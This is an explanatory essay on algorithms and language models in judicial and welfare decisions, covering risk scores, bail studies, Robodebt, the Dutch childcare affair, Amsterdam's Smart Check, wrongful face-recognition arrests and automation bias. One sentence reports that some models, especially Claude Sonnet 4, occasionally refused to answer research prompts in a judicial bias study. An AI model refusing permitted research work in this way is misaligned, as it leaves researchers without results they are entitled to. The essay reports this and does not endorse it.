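A stronger objection is that the task suited people unusually well. Participants read only a few facts, nearly all of them useful, and learned after every prediction whether it was correct, while a judge reads a messy file and may never learn whether the defendant reoffended. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. Under the original conditions, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%,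 nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid's.

The results were different when participants had to predict arrests for violent crime. Only 11% of defendants were later arrested for one. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they greatly overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. But a program that always answered "no" would also have been right 89% of the time.

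Ranking people by risk is a better test when the outcome is rare. Lin and colleagues used another set of defendants, 9% of whom returned to prison, and gave participants ten more facts about each person, such as drug use and employment. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with about 50% for a random half. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, an older checklist, and 80% for a simple statistical formula. The extra facts improved the formula's rankings but made little difference to the participants' rankings.

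None of these comparisons involved a judge or a deep network. Most also measured arrests rather than crimes. If two men sell the same drugs, the one who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again. Under the law, sentences also depend on what an offender deserves, which later arrests do not measure.

### Judges who overrule a score

In many American courts, the judge receives a risk score and may ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether judges improve on the score when they overrule it. They studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

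The city's algorithm was a scorecard that added up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of previous convictions. It recommended jail for people with the highest score for risk of a new arrest. Though simple, it predicted misconduct about as well as decision trees like those used in the New York study. Judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended jail.

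Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that differences in strictness did not affect the comparison. The defendants whom judges released missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

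The 90% figure depends on how the researchers handled selective labels. If they had assumed only that somewhere between none and all of the jailed defendants would have offended, the share of judges doing worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. To narrow this range, they used the fact that the duty rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if no one were jailed.

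The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would have released. Among those the judges actually released, the rate was roughly 16%. If these estimates are right, the judges would have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing everyone. But the algorithm would have done only about one percentage point better than choosing at random, a difference well within the margin of error. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these judges chose badly than that the algorithm chose well.

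The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They handled the facts on the scorecard much as their colleagues did, but seem to have made better use of other information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. So some people can spot exceptions like Meehl's man with the broken leg, but most of these judges also saw exceptions where there were none.

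The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its best judges, if it wanted to let only them overrule the algorithm.

The outcomes the study measured are close to the legal criteria, because judges in this city may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. However, the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. A judge who had an hour to question the defendant might do better.

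### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A court can also decide at random which cases come with a score. Kosuke Imai and his colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial, only about 40% of the total, and presents the results as an illustration of its method.

The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying anything. In about half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores risk using the defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history. The assessment isn't a deep network either. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation, based partly on how much risk the county will accept.

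Randomisation does not reveal how defendants who got cash bail would have behaved without it, but it does make the two groups comparable. Let B be the number in each group of 100 who would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows B, but it should be about the same in both groups. The judge's errors are then

errors = (B − number released who behaved well) + number released who did not

The part in brackets counts people who got cash bail needlessly. Suppose that without scores the judge releases 70 people, of whom 58 behave well and 12 do not. With scores, the judge releases 72, of whom 61 behave well and 11 do not. The errors fall from B − 46 to B − 50, a drop of four whatever the value of B.

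The experiment found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when shown the score and in 69.9% when not shown it, but the error rate hardly changed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm's recommendations had replaced the judge's decisions. They could not calculate this exactly, because the judge sometimes imposed cash bail where the algorithm would not have, so they calculated the best and worst possible results. Even in the best case, the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. When the outcome measured was a new violent arrest, it would also have made more errors overall.

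The comparison depends on how bad each kind of error is. When the outcome was missing court, the judge was clearly preferable only if one needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive about which was better. Some defendants can pay cash bail, so imposing it doesn't always mean jail.

One system in this study was a deep network, Meta's open language model Llama 3. The researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was harsher than the judge and made more errors. But it had not been trained on what happened to defendants in Dane County, and the researchers told it to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" without explaining how high that was. The result is weak evidence about how a network trained for the task, or the much more capable language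 models of 2026, would perform.

### Why the results differ

The Wisconsin trial and the study of overrides seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. In the study of overrides, Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they compared only how well the algorithm and the judge ranked defendants by risk. In the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's recommendations unchanged. In cases where the judge had no score, following those recommendations would have meant cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%.

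An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still make more errors if its cutoff is too strict. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would miss court:

| Decision | Gets cash bail | Would have missed court | Needless bail | Missed court dates | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 8 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Algorithm with a strict cutoff | 36 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Algorithm with the judge's rate | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
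| Everyone goes home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The algorithm in this example makes fewer errors than the judge when both make the same number of bail decisions, but more when it uses the stricter cutoff. Releasing everyone produces the fewest errors of all, which shows how heavily the comparison depends on treating needless bail as exactly as bad as a missed court date.

The studies also differ in whom they compare algorithms with. Lay people who get neatly summarized facts and instant feedback are not a good substitute for judges. A judge in Wisconsin may have been better at the job than most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for every court.

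Finally, even a good algorithm may have little effect when it only advises judges. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The effects can be larger in borderline cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. She thinks recommendations may change how much blame a judge risks. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while one who ignored it takes the blame alone.

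### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

Risk scores only predict behaviour, but language models can also take on a judge's work of applying law. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The participants decided an appeal in a fictional international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

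GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges were more favourable to the sympathetic defendant, and precedent made no clear difference to their decisions. Law students in the same experiment had behaved more like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

With only 31 judges, the original experiment could easily have missed an effect of precedent. About 15 judges received each version of the precedent, so even a difference of 30 percentage points between the two groups could have been due to chance. The judges' results were public long before GPT-4o existed, and its training data may have included them. But the model's answers didn't match those results, so memorization is not a good explanation for them.

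GPT-4o did better than the judges if the law requires following precedent. A Washington Post column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. The experiment can't show which, because it measured what influenced each decision and had no independent measure of whether the decision was right.

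Sympathy can improve or worsen a decision, depending on what causes it. Suppose an official is more generous to Nadia because she slept beside her son's hospital bed. The official may be correcting a rule that works badly in her case, as Aristotle recommended. If the official is more generous because Nadia writes a charming letter, a carer who writes badly has good reason to complain. A good judge should respond to the first cause, at least where the law allows it, and ignore the second. GPT-4o's insensitivity to sympathy would therefore be a weakness in the first case and a strength in the second. A better experiment would vary the two causes separately.

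Posner himself doesn't expect language models to replace judges any time soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

### Experiments with newer models

Several experiments from 2026 gave legal tasks to language models, which are deep neural networks. These experiments have no observed outcome, such as a missed court date, against which to check the models' decisions. They mostly measure how closely models agree with people or with each other, and that agreement is legally relevant only if the people or models are right.

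In sentencing, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, because nobody knows the correct one. Every model it tested was closer to that average than the judges were. A model can meet this standard and still be further than the judges from a plausible correct sentence, although the paper argues otherwise. Suppose two judges give three and seven years, and a model gives three and a half. The model is one and a half years from the judges' average of five, and each judge is two years from it. If the correct sentence is seven years, the model's squared error is 3.5² = 12.25, while the judges' average squared error is (16 + 0)/2 = 8.

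The study is still good evidence that models can avoid much of the noise in human sentencing. But if the judges are all too harsh on some kind of offender, a model that stays close to their average will be too harsh as well, and that harshness will raise its score on this benchmark.

Models also have biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested them for two that are well known in people. These are the *halo effect*, in which a person's prestige makes everything else about them seem better, and the *virtuous victim effect*, in which people think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. The models showed a weaker halo effect than people do and a stronger virtuous victim effect. Results also differed between models and between runs of the same model, and some models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer.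 Replacing a judge with one of these models would therefore reduce one bias and increase another, and an overall score for "fairness" could hide both changes.

Different models tend to give similar answers to legal questions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the researchers varied the models, their settings and the wording of the questions. This agreement would reduce noise, but it also makes a second model less useful for checking decisions, since it will catch few of the first model's mistakes if it usually makes the same ones.

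*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) shows the same problem in grading. Three people and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) assessed legal reasoning that language models had produced on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' marks correlated only weakly with the people's combined view (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the models' marks follow a pattern the models share rather than human judgement.

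That conclusion may be too hard on the models, because when three people agree this little, their combined view is unreliable. By a rough calculation, even a perfect grader's marks would correlate with it at only about 0.5, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is better than it looks. The low human agreement makes it hard to show either that models grade legal reasoning well or that they grade it badly.

Some judges and scholars hope models could make rulings more objective by supplying evidence of what legal words ordinarily mean. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. One reason to share their doubt is that a judge who consults a model still chooses which model to use and how to phrase the question. If she asks whether Nadia was "away from home" for 42 days, she will probably get a different answer than if she asks whether Nadia stopped caring for her son, and she can't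 learn from the model which question the ruling should depend on.

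## What happened when public bodies automated decisions

A judge who asks a language model the wrong question may get one case wrong, but an agency that builds the wrong question into a program can repeat the mistake for hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops it. Some of the worst known examples involved no neural network, so they don't show what deep networks understand. They are better evidence of what happens when an office stops reviewing cases individually.

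Whether a more intelligent machine would have helped depends on what went wrong. In a failure of *concept*, the system measures the wrong thing. In a failure of *judgement*, the measure is usually reasonable but doesn't fit a particular case, and nobody notices. In a failure of *institution*, people know about the mistake, or easily could, but the organisation doesn't correct it.

### Robodebt

Australians on welfare had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on those earnings. The tax office usually had only a total for the year. From 2015, a government scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. If they didn't match, the system asked the recipient to explain, sometimes about wages from several years earlier. If she did not supply better information, it spread the total evenly, often over the whole year:

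assumed fortnightly income = yearly income / 26

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. For the other half she earns nothing and claims the benefit. The system averages her yearly income of $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid $425 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. It bills her for $5,525, although she owes nothing.

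Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging treated people's earnings as if they were stable all year. Students' earnings were especially unlikely to be stable, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Whiteford had warned about the problem in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

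Robodebt used fixed rules rather than a neural network. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use artificial intelligence, but Data61, a state research body, warned that the data might not be good enough.

Before the scheme, staff investigated such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for payslips. With automation, the department aimed to start as many cases in a week as it usually started in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that it was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. Recipients had to find the missing evidence themselves, and many no longer had their old payslips.

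By November 2019 Robodebt had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

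The basic mistake was conceptual, since a person's average income over a year is not what they earned in a given fortnight. But the scheme lasted for more than four years because of the institution. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging. Their decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the department went on averaging everyone else's income. The inquiry found that by early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government responded by attacking its critics in the media. The Australian Government acknowledged this in its reply.

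The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that one had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and that the other had misled the national ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

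### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so families sometimes have to return money. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to pick out applications likely to contain errors.

The fullest account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The model was a scorecard, trained on correct and incorrect applications, that gave each application points on dozens of indicators and added them up. Nothing in this description suggests a deep network. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications without being able to see which indicators had raised a score, and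 payment could stop during the check.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The law required foreigners to be lawful residents to receive the benefit, as many are. The regulator found that the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and that its use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority removed the citizenship indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

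People did much of the damage themselves. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Staff could label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. A missing signature could be enough for the authority to demand back everything it had paid. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let her repay in instalments.

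Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt. It is unclear how many of them the model had selected. According to one account in the regulator's report, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. If that was the usual number, the model selected about 7,000 applications between 2013 and 2019. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Amnesty International itself does not claim that the model caused all the harm.

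The tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which also gave it a reason not to look for its own mistakes. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer. In 2017 the authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, and a director admitted nearly two years later that this was incorrect. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

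### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications, with these scandals in mind. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and to find a real problem in a larger share of them. It tested the system for bias before using it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the code and the results, which the city agreed to share.

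Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, not a deep network. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each fact about an applicant and adds up the results, so people can see how much each fact contributed. Smart Check used 15 facts, none of them gender or ethnic background, and sent every application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. The investigator could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and staff still decided whether to pay.

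The city tested the first version on past applications and had experts check the ones it flagged:

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants in order that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against people without Dutch citizenship, but the last suggests bias against Dutch citizens, because flags against them were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the second row, reasoning that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

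To narrow the gap in how its model treated applicants with Western nationalities and other applicants, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases of applicants with Western nationalities counted for more if they had deserved investigation and for less if they had not. In tests, most of the gap disappeared. But when the city tried the new version on live applications in the summer of 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city stopped the trial that November.

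Lighthouse Reports says conflicts between measures of fairness are mathematically guaranteed when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. Some conflict is unavoidable for a model that makes mistakes. Better predictions could reduce it, because a model that made no mistakes would wrongly flag nobody in either group, but the flagging rates in the first row would still differ.

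Smart Check would have needed a better target to make better predictions. It learned from cases that earlier caseworkers had considered worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, while staff normally flagged only about 7% of recipients, which probably helps explain why the system flagged too many people. A higher cutoff could have fixed the excess flagging, but it wouldn't have explained why the bias reversed.

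As an institution, Amsterdam did much better than the Dutch tax authority because it measured the errors, shared them with outsiders and abandoned a project it had spent years on. Applicants in the trial still went through unwarranted investigations.

### Arrests after face recognition

Face recognition uses deep neural networks, which turn each photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for the same person close together. To search for a suspect, police software compares the list for a picture from the crime scene with the lists for millions of stored photographs, and returns the photographs whose lists are closest.

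In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry picture from the shop's camera with his driving licence photograph. A security contractor, who had only watched the video, had then picked him out of six photographs. When officers showed Williams the picture, he held it beside his face to show them it was someone else. They kept him in custody for about 30 hours.

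The contractor's choice did not independently confirm the software's result. The software had searched for a man who resembled the thief, so a person looking at the same video was also likely to find him the most similar of the six.

A search of a large face database will almost inevitably turn up lookalikes. If a system wrongly matches only one pair of faces in a million, a search of 50 million photographs will produce about 50 false matches. If the offender is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. In 2019, the American standards institute NIST tested many systems and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. The best systems have improved considerably since then.

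In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another facial recognition match. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video showed no sign of pregnancy. The officers could see the difference when they came to her door, so the arrest was a failure of human judgement. It was also an institutional failure, because the Williams case had been in the news for more than two years. In 2024, to settle Williams's lawsuit, Detroit finally agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based on a match alone, or put someone in a photo line-up just because the software had suggested them.

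The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after face recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always tell defendants that they used the technology.

### What a better machine would have prevented

Comparing each public body's program with an imaginary, tireless expert given the same data and orders helps to show how much the program's lack of understanding mattered.

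Australia's scheme averaged people's yearly income to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. An expert would have realised immediately that a yearly total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. She could have prevented the scandal if she had been free to ask for payslips and to drop cases without them. But she would have been under orders to average the income, and tribunal members who understood the problem had been unable to stop the scheme. A language model that wrote a warning on every file would have done no better if the department had ignored the warnings.

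The Dutch expert could have told a forgotten signature from fraud and might have spared many parents the accusation. She would also have known that foreigners living lawfully in the country can claim benefits. But as long as the authority insisted on taking back the full amount, it would still have ruined families whose paperwork did contain errors.

In Amsterdam, an expert might have chosen better cases to investigate, but would first have had to ask what "worth investigating" meant. Better understanding would have helped most in Detroit. A detective, or a system that could reason about the whole file, should have noticed the pregnancy and been prepared to conclude that none of the candidates was the thief.

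Systems with better understanding could have prevented most of the failures of judgement and some of the failures of concept, but they would have done little about the failures of institution, which did the most harm in Australia and the Netherlands. Claimants there might have fared better under a system that understood less but had a quick way to correct mistakes than under one that understood more but was slow to correct them.

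### A person who checks the output

The usual remedy is to have a person review what the system produces. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, others insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful". He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human reviewer can make a faulty system seem acceptable and gives the agency someone to blame.

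Much of the evidence concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that alerted them to important events and was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, while students without the computer noticed the same events 97% of the time.

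Wrong advice from a computer can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

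A reviewer who has no bias towards the machine may also find the task too hard. David White and colleagues (2015) tested how well people check the candidate matches that a face recognition system selects for passport applications. With photographs of adults, participants made errors more than half of the time, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners with much more training did 20 percentage points better.

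Not every study finds that people defer to machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other information pointed the other way. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the last were all civil servants. The result is somewhat reassuring about machines in particular, but participants might have trusted both sources too much.

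The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A program gives them a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them which scores were wrong and overruling the program could require a supervisor's approval.

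### What a reviewer needs

The hotline workers had information besides the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. The Dutch officials had a high score and no explanation, so they knew that something was supposed to be wrong before they knew what to look for. An official who gets only the entry "42 days absent" also needs to read Nadia's letter, preferably before she sees the program's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that design features such as making people decide first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked these designs less.

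Checking decisions takes staff time, which agencies often automate to save. If an official had spent half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices, the checks would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or nearly 300 people working 35 hours each. An agency can reduce this work by checking only some cases, but it should then disclose that nobody has reviewed the rest.

A reviewer also needs the authority to change the result without being penalised. In the bail cases, judges could freely overrule a score and most of them made worse choices, so authority alone doesn't produce good decisions. But without it, a reviewer who spots an error can't correct it. And if she can correct one file but not the rule behind it, as was the case for the Australian tribunal members, thousands of other people will still get wrong bills.

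An office can test whether its reviewers catch errors by slipping in outputs it knows are wrong. If they catch 15 of 50, they are missing 70% of such errors. The rate at which they overrule the system is much less informative, since a low rate may mean they have stopped reading. Green similarly wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it, and to let the public or its representatives decide whether to use the system.

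According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission proposed giving people a clear way to seek review, with an explanation in plain language. It also wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Whiteford's warning in 2017 suggests that outside scrutiny might have helped, but only if the government had been willing to listen.

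### Systems in use by 2026

Systems that decide without a person mostly apply fixed rules. German law has allowed tax offices to issue fully automated assessments since 2017, and a risk filter sends unusual returns to an official. Taxpayers can object if the program gets something wrong.

Other systems are used to select people for checks. The Dutch tax authority was still using automated selection for tax returns and benefit claims in 2024, when the minister asked the regulator for advice that became Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). Britain's welfare department uses machine learning to flag requests for advance payments.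 An internal assessment that became public in late 2024 found that the system selected people of different ages and nationalities at different rates. The department replied that a member of staff always makes the final decision, but this safeguard works only if that person catches the system's errors.

Public bodies have used language models mainly to summarise and draft text. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in Britain, tried a tool that summarises interviews with applicants. In its 2025 evaluation, it reported that the tool saved 23 minutes per case, and that 9% of the summaries were removed from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. An asylum claim may depend on whether the applicant's story is consistent, so a missing detail can matter a great deal, and an official who relies on the summary may never learn of it.

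Courts have been more cautious than some headlines suggested. In 2019 several news outlets reported that Estonia was building a robot judge for small claims, but its justice ministry said in 2022 that no such project existed. Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a system called MARIA in December 2024 to draft summaries and reports for its judges. In the same year, a court in Shenzhen, China, introduced a language model that helps with cases from filing to the draft judgment, although China's highest court has said that AI may only assist judges. In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used a chatbot to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute. He said he had checked the summaries and made the decision himself.

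Much of this record dates from 2024 and 2025, so some pilot projects may have become routine since. None of these courts has let a deep network decide a contested case alone. But judges who start from a machine's draft are in much the same position as the radiologists who started from a machine's suggestions, and the courts have published little evidence of how often judges find the mistakes in those drafts.
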